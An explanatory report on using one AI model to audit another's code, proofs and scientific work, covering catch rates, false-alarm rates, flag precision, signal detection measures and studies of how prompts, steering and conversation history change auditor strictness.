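# Using one AI model to audit another: catch rates, false alarms and when an auditor is worth deploying

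## What does it mean for one AI model to audit another?

AI models write programs, answer questions and prove theorems, and some of what they produce is wrong. One way to find the mistakes is to give the work to another AI model and ask whether it is correct. The model that did the work is the *author*, and the model that checks it is the *auditor*. Research papers also call the author a generator, solver or prover, and the auditor a verifier, critic, judge, reviewer or monitor. The auditor either accepts the work or flags it as containing an error. The author and auditor can be different models, or the same model run twice with different instructions. Some auditors also look for deliberate sabotage, but this report is mainly about unintentional errors.

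*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), for example, describes and measures CrossAudit, a system in which one model writes files into a code repository and a model from a different company reads them. Ordinary programs first run fixed checks, such as whether every file the work depends on exists. The auditor then returns a list of findings and grades each one as a blocker or as advice. A single blocker flags the work. Depending on the project's settings, flagged work either goes back to the model that wrote it, which gets three rounds of revision by default, or goes to a person for review.

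The system can also simply withhold flagged work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where the system discards each flagged answer and the author model tries the problem again until the auditor accepts an answer.

Arrangements like these are now common, largely because AI writes more code than people can read. On the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests in a month. Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90% of the company's code, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had already reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that code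 output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. It now runs AI auditors on nearly every pull request, though a person still has to approve the change. At OpenAI, an AI auditor reads every internal pull request, and by October 2025 the same system was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

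### The four outcomes

The work is either faulty or correct, and the auditor either flags it or accepts it, so an audit can end in four ways.

| | The auditor flags it | The auditor accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work is faulty | catch | miss |
| The work is correct | false alarm | correct acceptance |

Five rates summarise how often each of these happens:

- The *error rate* (e) is the share of the author's work that is faulty before any audit. It is also called the base rate.
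- The *catch rate* (c) is the share of faulty work that the auditor flags.
- The *miss rate* is the share of faulty work that the auditor accepts, so it equals 1 − c.
- The *false-alarm rate* (f) is the share of correct work that the auditor flags.
- *Flag precision* is the share of flags that point at work that really is faulty.

The catch rate is the share of faulty work that the auditor flags, while the false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that it flags. A catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% therefore give eight correct flags for every false one only if half the work is faulty. If far more of the work is correct than faulty, a larger share of the flags will be false.

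By this definition, flagging faulty work also counts as a catch when the auditor's reason is bad. One of Dong's experiments used 25 scientific reports, each with a wrong number that appeared consistently in the log, the results file and the text. The auditor flagged 23 of them, but it based two of those flags on its own miscalculations. The catch rate is 92% by this definition, but 84% if those two flags are excluded.

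### Papers disagree about which verdict is "positive"

The meaning of "positive" varies between papers on auditing. In statistics, a test result is positive when the test detects its target, but some papers treat errors as the auditor's target and others treat correct answers as the target.

Dong uses "false positive" to mean a flag on correct code. Lu and colleagues study auditors that pick good answers out of a pool, so they use the term for a wrong answer that the auditor accepted. A false positive rate of 16% in Dong's paper means that the auditor flagged 16 of every 100 correct programs. In the paper by Lu and colleagues, the same figure would mean that the auditor accepted 16 of every 100 wrong answers.

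*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also treats acceptance as the positive verdict but reports the complementary rates. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) avoids the problem by using the terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance", which are hard to misread.

| Paper | Its term | Equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dong | recall | catch rate |
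| Dong | false-positive rate | false-alarm rate |
| Farrag | false rejection | false-alarm rate |
| Farrag | false acceptance | miss rate |
| Lu and colleagues | false positive rate | miss rate |
| Lu and colleagues | false negative rate | false-alarm rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | true positive rate | 1 − false-alarm rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | true negative rate | catch rate |
| Trębacz and colleagues | recall | catch rate |
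| Trębacz and colleagues | precision | flag precision |

Papers also define "precision" differently. Trębacz and colleagues use it for the share of flags that are right, while Lu and colleagues use it for the share of *accepted* answers that are right, which can be high when the first share is low.

From here on, every figure appears as a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, whatever its source calls it.

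### How often is a flag right?

Someone who receives a flag wants to know how likely the work is to be faulty. That depends on how often the author makes mistakes, as well as on the auditor's catch rate and false-alarm rate.

Take all of the author's work. A share e of it is faulty, and the auditor flags a share c of that, so true flags make up ec of the total. The remaining 1 − e is correct, and the auditor flags a share f of that, so false flags make up (1 − e)f. Flag precision is the true flags divided by all flags:

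flag precision = ec / (ec + (1 − e)f)

Suppose the author produces 1,000 answers, and the auditor has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 5% of the answers are faulty, the auditor flags 40 of the 50 faulty answers and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 30% of its 135 flags are right. If half of the answers are faulty, the same auditor raises 400 true flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of its flags are right.

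| Error rate | True flags | False flags | Flag precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The formula is easier to work out mentally using odds. Before the audit, the odds that a piece of work is faulty are e:(1 − e). A flag multiplies those odds by c/f, which is 8 for this auditor. At a 5% error rate, the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19, which is the 30% probability in the table. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the odds before the audit are higher than 1:8, meaning an error rate above one in nine, or about 11%.

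So if the author model improves while the auditor's catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same, a flag becomes less likely to point to a real fault, because there are fewer faults to catch and more correct work to flag by mistake.

This matters when reading benchmark results, since researchers often build test sets with roughly equal amounts of faulty and correct work. Zhou and colleagues gave their auditors four correct and four incorrect answers to each problem where they could. Farrag used pairs of programs, one correct and one with a bug, and had six models audit them. When the models had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they flagged 99.2% of the buggy programs and 5.9% of the correct ones, after Farrag had corrected errors in the benchmark's labels. At those rates, 94% of flags are right if half the programs are buggy. Farrag also considers 10 buggy programs among 100 submissions,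 which is closer to what a working programmer might see. The auditors would raise about 9.9 true flags and 5.3 false ones, so 65% of flags would be right. With one buggy program in 100, about 15% would be.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate do not automatically change with the share of work that is faulty, which is a good reason to report them and let readers apply their own error rate. Both can still vary by author or kind of task.

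### Why accuracy is a poor score

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a very poor way to grade an auditor when faults are rare.

If 5% of the work is faulty, an auditor that accepts everything without reading it is right 95% of the time. The auditor in the worked example has an 80% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 answers, it gives the right verdict on 40 faulty ones and 855 correct ones, so its accuracy is 89.5%, lower than that of the auditor that catches nothing.

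Zhou and colleagues instead use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct work that the auditor accepts. The do-nothing auditor gets 50% on this measure whatever the error rate, and the other gets 85%. This measure is much better, but it still combines two rates into one number. An auditor that catches every fault and raises false alarms on 30% of correct work also gets 85%. At a 5% error rate, it would raise 285 false flags per 1,000 answers along with 50 true ones. Whether the ten extra catches justify the false alarms depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do.

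A catch rate is close to uninformative without the false-alarm rate measured alongside it, since an auditor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. People can also make most auditors stricter or more lenient, for example by changing the instructions, and this tends to raise or lower both rates together.

### Who decides what is faulty?

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which work is faulty. Researchers call the standard that decides this the *ground truth*, and it has to be independent of the auditor. They can establish it by several methods, which fail in different ways.

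For code, the usual choice is *hidden tests*. In Dong's main experiment, the author model wrote a short Python function from a description and some visible tests. Dong discarded solutions that failed the visible tests and judged the rest by a larger set of tests that neither the author model nor the auditor saw. About 10% of the solutions failed these hidden tests and counted as faulty; the rest counted as correct. The faulty solutions were hard cases because the visible tests had already removed the easy ones, so the catch rate on them probably understates what the auditor would catch among all the mistakes a model makes.

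"Correct" here means only that the program passed the tests, which can miss errors. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) documents 589 programs that AtCoder, a competitive programming site, had accepted although they crashed or gave wrong output on inputs that the rules allowed. If an auditor had flagged one of those programs, a researcher relying on the official tests would have recorded a false alarm. Farrag found that the test code in a published version of the popular MBPP benchmark defined the checks but never ran them, so a wrong output could not make a program fail.

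For mathematics and exam questions, researchers use *known answers*. A program compares the author's final answer with the one on file or, for a puzzle such as Sudoku with many possible solutions, checks it against the rules. Because the checking is automatic, experiments can be very large. Zhou and colleagues used more than 4,000 problems, and Lu and colleagues ran 37 models on nine benchmarks. But the program checks only the final answer, so if the author reaches the right number by invalid reasoning and the auditor objects to the reasoning, the objection is counted as a false alarm.

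When no test or answer key exists, researchers use *expert labels*, which are judgments by experts who read the work. These are expensive, so experts often label only a small sample, which researchers use to check a cheaper model that labels the rest. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security independently judged whether each of 50 findings matched a known vulnerability. They agreed with each other on all 50, and the model judge's answers matched theirs on 48.

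Experts who read only what the auditor flagged can measure flag precision but not the catch rate, because they never see the faults that the auditor missed. To estimate a catch rate, Trębacz and colleagues had to use a list of problems that people had already confirmed. They acknowledge that if an auditor with more time to think raises a new problem, the list cannot show whether it is real.

The remaining option is to start with correct work and break it on purpose. The researcher knows where each of these *planted faults* is, and can check whether the auditor found that fault or just objected to something. One of Farrag's buggy programs was supposed to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The auditor, Claude Haiku, found the actual bug by tracing the case of 35 and 21 and showing that the function would keep calling itself with 14 and 21. However, faults that people plant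 may not resemble the ones that models make by themselves.

The half of the test set that is supposed to be correct may also contain errors. Dong built 74 scientific reports that were meant to be free of defects, and the auditor flagged 12 of them. A review of each flag after the experiment found that eight had correctly identified defects that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. The false-alarm rate is 16% if all 12 flags are counted as false, but about 6% (4 out of 66) if the eight defective reports are excluded.

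## Is a low false-alarm rate a sign of skill or of leniency?

An auditor that raises few false alarms may be good at telling correct work from faulty work, or it may flag very little. The false-alarm rate can be the same in both cases. Psychologists faced this problem when testing how well people detect faint sounds and lights, and by the 1960s they were using *signal detection theory* to separate the two explanations. Researchers now apply it to AI auditors.

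### Suspicion and the threshold

The theory assumes that an auditor gives each piece of work a single suspicion score and flags the work if the score is above a threshold. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes airport screening in these terms. Bags that contain a prohibited item look more suspicious on average than bags that don't, but some harmless bags look more suspicious than some dangerous ones, so any threshold will lead to some mistakes.

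Lowering an AI auditor's threshold likewise makes it stricter, and raising it makes it more lenient, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate tend to rise and fall together. Moving the threshold does not make the auditor better at telling faulty work from correct work. That ability depends on how little the two groups' suspicion scores overlap.

An auditor's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve) plots its catch rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The curve starts where the auditor flags nothing, so both rates are zero, and ends where it flags everything, so both are 100%. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal line, because it flags the same share of faulty and correct work at any threshold. The better the auditor, the further its curve rises above the diagonal. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty piece of work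 gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect auditor.

An auditor with one fixed set of instructions has a single operating point on its curve of catch rate against false-alarm rate. Making the auditor stricter or more lenient moves that point along the same curve, while a change in skill moves it to a different curve.

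### Putting numbers on skill and strictness

If an auditor's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for faulty and for correct work, its catch rate and false-alarm rate are enough to work out both its skill and its strictness. The calculation uses a function z(p), which gives the point below which a share p of a bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84.

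The auditor flags a share f of correct work, so its threshold must be −z(f) standard deviations above the average suspicion for correct work. It flags a share c of faulty work, so the same threshold must be −z(c) above the average for faulty work. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the gap between the two averages. This gap is the standard measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"):

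d′ = z(c) − z(f)

The *criterion* is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages:

criterion = −(z(c) + z(f)) / 2

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses these formulas to study when language models decide to act. For an auditor, a positive criterion means leniency and a negative one strictness. Psychologists call a positive criterion "conservative" because the observer is cautious about reporting a signal. The term is confusing here because an auditor that is cautious about flagging is lenient.

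Take two auditors:

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor A | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0 |
| Auditor B | 60% | 8% | 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66 | 0.58 |

Auditor B raises less than half as many false alarms as Auditor A on the same correct work, but it is no better at telling faulty work from correct work. If A's threshold were raised until it flagged only 8% of correct work, A would catch 61% of the faults, almost exactly the share that B catches.

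Strictness still matters a lot to whoever has to read the flags. The next table shows auditor A at different points on its curve, for 1,000 answers of which 50 are faulty.

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Faults caught | False flags | Flag precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 26% | 13 | 10 | 58% |
| 5% | 52% | 26 | 48 | 35% |
| 8% | 61% | 30 | 76 | 29% |
| 20% | 80% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
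| 40% | 92% | 46 | 380 | 11% |

Flag precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls from 58% to 11% with no change in the auditor's skill. So if a company reports that most of its auditor's flags are correct, the auditor may be skilled or merely lenient.

These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, which real auditors may not fit. d′ is also unreliable when the catch rate is close to 100%, because z rises steeply there (2.33 at 99%, 3.09 at 99.9%), so a few misses can change the result a lot.

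### How one audit affects the next

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) uses d′ and the criterion to study a common arrangement in which a model audits and repairs a piece of work, then audits the next piece in the same conversation.

The test material came from ProcessBench, a set of step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first wrong step. It included 929 correct solutions and 929 faulty ones from the same mix of sources. Three models audited them, eight times each, under five wordings of the request. Under the main wording, with no earlier conversation, Qwen3.6-27B flagged 18.5% of the correct solutions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B flagged 23.2% and Ministral-3-14B flagged 69.1%.

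The researchers then added, before the request, a completed exchange in which the same model had audited and repaired a different solution. They did this for 465 of the correct solutions and all the faulty ones, and left the wording of the new task unchanged. For comparison, they tried an exchange of the same length in which the model had only restated a problem in its own words.

The audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the restatement, across all 15 combinations of model and wording. The restatement itself made little difference, so the drop did not come from simply having an earlier conversation.

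Results on the faulty solutions show how the catch rate changed. This table compares the models under the main wording, with no earlier conversation and with one containing their own audit and repair. The last two columns are calculated from the rates using the formulas above.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | 2.2 → 2.3 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
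| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 2.0 → 2.1 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% → 62.6% | 96.9% → 95.7% | 1.4 → 1.4 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate both fell on every model, as they would under a higher threshold. The criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and this change was statistically significant in 13 of them, while the change in d′ was not significant in any.

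That is good evidence that the threshold moved, but much weaker evidence that skill stayed the same. As Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out, their test was half as sensitive to a change in d′ as to a change in the criterion, and the estimate of d′ rose in 13 of the 15 combinations. On Qwen3.6-27B under the main wording, the estimated rise in d′ (about 0.09) is larger than the rise in the criterion (about 0.06).

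The extra leniency was probably useful here. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms from the runs without earlier conversation and judged that 41 (82%) were simply wrong. Eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and in one case the benchmark's label looked mistaken. One false alarm confirmed that 5 trees × 6 lemons × 10 years makes 300 but still cited "unit isolation" as a problem. This check covers one model, one wording and one person's judgement, so it is weak evidence about the two Qwen models.

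The trade is also better when fewer solutions are faulty. At Ministral's rates, if half of 1,000 solutions are faulty, the earlier audit and repair prevents about 32 false alarms and causes 6 extra misses. If 5% are faulty, it prevents about 60 false alarms and causes less than one extra miss.

An earlier audit might have this effect because models repeat their earlier verdicts, and most of the Qwen models' earlier audits had ended in "correct". To test this, the researchers used earlier exchanges about faulty solutions, in which the model was supposed to find and correct an error. If models repeat earlier verdicts, these exchanges should lead to more flags. On Ministral they led to fewer, cutting false alarms by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points under all five wordings. The test was less informative on the other two models. For example, Qwen3.6-27B still declared the solution correct in 37 of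 its 50 "repairs". Different parts of the exchange mattered for different models, and the cause of the effect remains unknown.

In the main experiment, the models answered without reasoning first. When the researchers turned reasoning on for the two Qwen models, false-alarm rates fell to 6.3% and 5.9%, and the audit and repair lowered them by another 1.3 and 1.1 points compared with the restatement. d′ hardly moved while the criterion rose, so the case that only the threshold changed is stronger than in the main experiment.

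However, the effect does not hold for every model. The researchers had excluded two Gemma models because instructions to be strict or lenient did not change their false-alarm rates. For one of them, the audit and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points. All five models were open-weight, so the result may not carry over to the strongest commercial auditors.

### Instructions and steering

The most obvious way to change an auditor's strictness is to ask for it in the prompt. Mazaheri and Mazaheri added a sentence saying that errors were rare and that reviewers got more criticism for false alarms than for misses. This lowered the false-alarm rate by 13.9 points on Ministral and 4.1 on Qwen3.6-27B. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the drop was 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero, although an instruction to be strict raised the same model's false-alarm rate by 12.3 points.

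They also told each model that it would have to repair the work itself, either only if it reported an error or in every case. Qwen3.6-27B flagged about 3 points more of the correct solutions when it had to make a repair only after reporting an error, even though a flag then meant more work.

Asking an auditor to be stricter can also change its skill, for better or worse. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard prompt with one that told the auditor to be more critical, counting a catch only if the auditor named the right step. On ProcessBench's easiest problems, the stricter prompt raised the small model Qwen3-1.7B's catch rate from 17.9% to 22.2% and its false-alarm rate from 3.6% to 23.3%. On a harder set, the larger Qwen3-8B improved on both measures, with catches rising from 58.4% to 66.8% and false alarms falling from 17.0% to 15.0%.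 A change of threshold alone would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the prompt must have made the larger model better at the task.

The same researchers also changed the auditor's strictness by altering its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) instead of its prompt. They had the auditor check the same faulty solutions many times and compared its activations just before it accepted the faulty step with those just before it rejected the step. Adding the average difference to Qwen3-8B's activations as it worked made it stricter, and at the best setting it accepted a third fewer faulty solutions. A similar adjustment towards leniency cut false alarms by 56.5%.

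Each adjustment tended to reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other when applied to every solution. To avoid this, the researchers trained a small classifier to guess from the activations whether a solution was correct, then steered the auditor towards strictness or leniency accordingly. On the harder set, this raised Qwen3-8B's catch rate from 66.8% to 68.7% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 15.0% to 13.1%. Both rates could improve because the classifier added information that the auditor was not using.

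Other interventions change both skill and strictness. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a model that judges hazards in images towards fear. The model became far stricter, with its criterion falling from 1.35 to −0.16, but its skill (d′) also fell, from 1.52 to 1.03. Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also affected both.

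### The tone of the conversation

Many systems save money by having a model judge one item after another in a single conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how this affects the verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts changed a model's usual answer in 15.3% of cases, and five had about as much effect as fifty. The effect was largest on items where a model's answers already varied.

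The direction of the change is less clear. Temkit concludes that models drift towards the verdicts already in the conversation, and towards "no" overall. But by the paper's definition of its score, a history of mostly "no" verdicts made "no" about 11 points less likely, while a history of mostly "yes" verdicts made "yes" about 5 points more likely. Detailed results for two of the models support this reading of the score. When asked whether code was ready for production, both started with a probability of about 13% to 14% for "yes", and it rose after either kind of history.

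If so, a run of earlier verdicts tends to make an auditor more lenient, whatever those verdicts were. That would fit Mazaheri and Mazaheri's result, which they present as contradicting Temkit's. Either way, starting a fresh conversation for each important item, as Temkit advises, removes the problem.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

Developers often want an auditor to explain each flag and suggest a fix. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that asking for both can make auditors much stricter. They gave five models correct and buggy versions of short programs and asked for a verdict alone, with an explanation, or with an explanation and a fix.

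Asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix cut its misses from 4 to 0 on 164 pairs of programs from the HumanEval benchmark, but raised its false alarms from 43 to 120, or about 19 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. In nearly half of the false alarms across all the models, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example that could be checked. In another 14%, it relied on requirements that the task had never stated.

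On 40 pairs from another benchmark, QuixBugs, the same request raised Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate from 52.5% to 77.5% and lowered its catch rate from 72.5% to 70%. With the longer prompt, the model therefore flagged correct programs more often than buggy ones. A lower threshold alone would have raised both rates, so some of the damage was to the model's skill.

Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models and found a much smaller effect. With corrected labels, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for a verdict with an explanation and a fix, and the catch rate hardly changed. Better models account for part of the difference between the studies. With the original labels and scoring, the newer models flagged 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original study. Correcting the labels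 also lowered the false-alarm rate, because many of the flags first counted as false alarms turned out to concern real defects.

An explanation from the *author* can also make an auditor stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check whether a recommended restaurant met a customer's requirements. Sometimes the recommendation came with an account of how carefully the author had checked it. The catch rate stayed at 99% or above with these accounts, but a detailed one raised the average false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%.

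When the auditors read a detailed account from the author, their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, apparently because they became stricter rather than less skilled. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7. These values of d′ are rough because there were so few misses, but there is no sign that discrimination got worse. Much of the strictness arose because the auditors saw customer reviews without being told which restaurant each one described. Adding that label cut the worst model's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65% when it read the most elaborate account. The author's account affected the two Claude Opus models much less than the other three.

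### How to compare two auditors

Comparing two auditors requires both their catch rates and their false-alarm rates. An auditor that catches more faults with fewer false alarms is better at telling faulty work from correct work, but one that catches more faults with more false alarms may only be stricter. The fair test is to adjust the thresholds until both auditors flag the same share of correct work, then see which catches more faults.

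One way to get an adjustable threshold is to ask the auditor how confident it is and ignore flags below a cut-off. This works only if confidence is lower when the auditor is wrong. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-next-80B's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so a cut-off would have removed few of its false alarms. Another option is to try several prompts of different strictness. If a paper gives only one pair of rates for each auditor, d′ is a reasonable substitute when its assumptions hold.

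Jin and Chen's results on HumanEval show that comparing auditors by false-alarm rate alone can mislead. When asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o flagged 73.2% of correct programs and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 34.1%, which makes Gemini look like the better auditor. When asked for a verdict alone, the two had nearly equal false-alarm rates, 26.2% and 25.6%, but GPT-4o caught 97.6% of the bugs and Gemini caught 91.5%.

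## What catch rates and false-alarm rates have been measured, and can they be trusted?

Many studies of AI auditors report a catch rate, but far fewer also report the false-alarm rate. Dong's experiments with CrossAudit give both for short programs, scientific code and tables of data.

### Short programs

In Dong's main experiment, the author model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each of 540 Python problems twice. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, 910 also passed the hidden tests and 110 failed them. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra from a different company, checked all 110 faulty programs and 150 of the correct ones. For each, it received the task description, the visible tests and the program.

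The same auditor read each program eight times independently, and a program counted as flagged if any reading produced a blocker. The auditor caught 33 of the 110 faulty programs (30.0%) and flagged 24 of the 150 correct ones (16.0%). A single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs.

A flag from this auditor is weak evidence that a program is faulty. Across all 1,020 programs, the auditor would raise about 33 true flags and 146 false ones, so only 18% of flagged programs would be faulty, compared with 11% of all programs.

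When the rulebook for CrossAudit's auditor included an extra sentence telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover, eight readings caught 60.9% of the faulty programs and flagged 36.7% of the correct ones. By the formulas in the previous section, the criterion fell from 0.76 to 0.03, while d′ rose only from 0.47 to 0.62, so the sentence mainly made the auditor more likely to flag any program. About 17% of its flags would be right, almost the same as before, but it would catch twice as many faults.

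A smaller test checked whether the extra flags led to better code by having the author model revise its program once after the audit. The extra sentence raised the number of flags on 56 faulty programs from 10 to 25, and added 7 flags on 56 correct ones. The share of programs that passed the hidden tests after revision rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 12.1, so the sentence may have made no difference to the code.

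The measured rates also depend on which findings count as flags. If advisory findings count as well as blockers, the original auditor's rates become 34.5% and 19.3%, and its ranking against a stronger auditor reverses.

Some of the faults may have been impossible to find from the information given. In twenty readings, three auditors never flagged 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two models rated those 57 and agreed that in 44 of them, the written description did not settle what the program should return on the input it failed. If that is right, the 30% catch rate partly reflects unclear descriptions in the benchmark, not just the auditors' ability. However, one of the two raters was the Claude agent that had designed and run the studies under Dong's direction, and no human rated the programs. Another model, answering a slightly different question, judged the description inadequate for 38 of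 the 57.

Dong then tried adding the missing information. A model wrote an extra rule into the descriptions of 32 of these programs, and the auditor identified the real fault in nine, up from none. The extra rule directly contradicted the hidden tests in all of the other 23 programs and in none of the nine. That fits the idea that vague descriptions cause misses, but the nine successes came from only five problems, which is too few to rule out chance.

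### Scientific code

The second set of programs came from SciCode, a benchmark that breaks research problems into steps and has numerical tests for each step, written by scientists. Claude Haiku again wrote the code, producing 81 faulty programs and 150 correct ones for the audit. This time the auditor saw no tests.

At first, the task description opened with the whole research problem, although each program only had to carry out one step. With eight readings, the auditor caught 87.7% of the faulty programs but also flagged 68.7% of the correct ones. It flagged some of the correct programs for not solving the whole problem.

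Dong then reworded the task to name the single step as the deliverable, and left the programs unchanged. The false-alarm rate fell to 36.0% and the catch rate to 72.8%. A higher threshold for flagging code explains much of both drops, but d′ also rose from about 0.7 to 1.0, which suggests that the auditor better distinguished faulty code from correct code once the task made clear what the code was for. With a single reading under the new wording, the catch rate was 61.7% and the false-alarm rate was 19.8%.

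### Coded checks and model auditors

An ordinary program can check for some kinds of error. Dong compared such programs with the model auditor on scientific results and on data.

The results study used 74 small packages, each in a clean and a faulty version. Each package contained a program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report. In 49 of the faulty packages, a number did not match across the log, the results file and the report. The other 25 contained the consistent errors described earlier, which Dong calls fabrications. The numbers in these 25 were either a thousand times too large or 5% off.

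The coded check traced each number in the report back to its source. It flagged all 49 inconsistent packages, none of the 25 consistent ones and none of the clean ones. With four readings, the model auditor flagged 23 of the 25 consistent packages, usually by working out the answer from the code. For example, one report gave a value of 1,000 for the difference between two probability distributions, and the auditor calculated that it should be 1. The auditor's catch rate on the 49 inconsistent packages is not informative, because its prompt already included the coded check's findings.

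Rerunning the program and comparing its output with the report caught 70 of the 74 faults. It missed four because the correct output was so close to zero that the change fell within the comparison's tolerance.

The data study used 280 tables of 120 rows, taken from four public datasets in the physical sciences. Half were clean, and the other half each contained one of seven planted faults, such as mixed units or duplicated rows. The coded checks came from each dataset's documentation, and the model read each table four times.

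| | Faulty tables flagged | Clean tables flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coded checks | 92 of 140 (65.7%) | 0 of 140 |
| Model auditor | 65 of 140 (46.4%) | 4 of 140 (2.9%) |
| Either one | 112 of 140 (80.0%) | 4 of 140 (2.9%) |

The model did worse than the coded checks on every type of fault they were written to catch, and it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows. But it flagged 20 faulty tables that the coded checks missed, and correctly identified the fault in 18 of them. One of these tables gave an average atomic radius of 1.6 picometres, which the model flagged as impossible because the atoms' radii differed by 135 picometres. The planted fault was a mix-up of units.

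The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the auditing model. When Claude Haiku audited the same tables, it flagged 67 of the 140 clean ones. In at least 48 of those cases, it made a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong row count.

### Papers, proofs and pull requests

Results from other fields are harder to compare, mostly because the false-alarm rate is missing or means something else.

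Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. Their own system, Skepthical, did best on the astrophysics papers, catching 70.6% of the errors. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with a long, detailed prompt caught 81.1%. The weakest of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught about 11% to 12% with a one-sentence prompt. The longer prompt raised this to 37% in astrophysics and 51% in machine learning.

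The "false-positive rate" in that paper is the share of flags on the original papers that were clearly false. The paper does not report the share of clean papers that got a false flag. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 original astrophysics papers, and three of those flags (2.8%) were clearly false. Between one and three of the 15 papers, or 7% to 20%, therefore got a clearly false flag.

The share of flags that are false can also rise when an auditor raises fewer false flags. On the machine-learning papers, the longer prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9 but cut its total flags from 131 to 69, so its "false-positive rate" rose from 9% to 13%. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A part of Skepthical decided which mathematics flags were false, so Skepthical's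 own score on them deserves some caution.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' verdicts on proofs of olympiad-level problems with experts' grades. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%, but the catch rate and false-alarm rate both changed with the prompt. When the prompt demanded step-by-step checking, most models missed close to zero faulty proofs but rejected many more correct ones. With prompts designed to hunt for errors, models flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The definition of "correct" was strict, since a proof that scored six marks out of seven counted as faulty in two of the three datasets.

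Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report both rates in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They used a panel of three models to find solutions to hard science problems that reached the right answer by guessing or searching instead of deriving it. PhD-level experts judged 103 solutions to be shortcuts of this kind and 190 to be sound. The panel caught 63 of the shortcuts (61%) and flagged 32 of the sound solutions (17%). Bad methods may be harder to judge than wrong answers.

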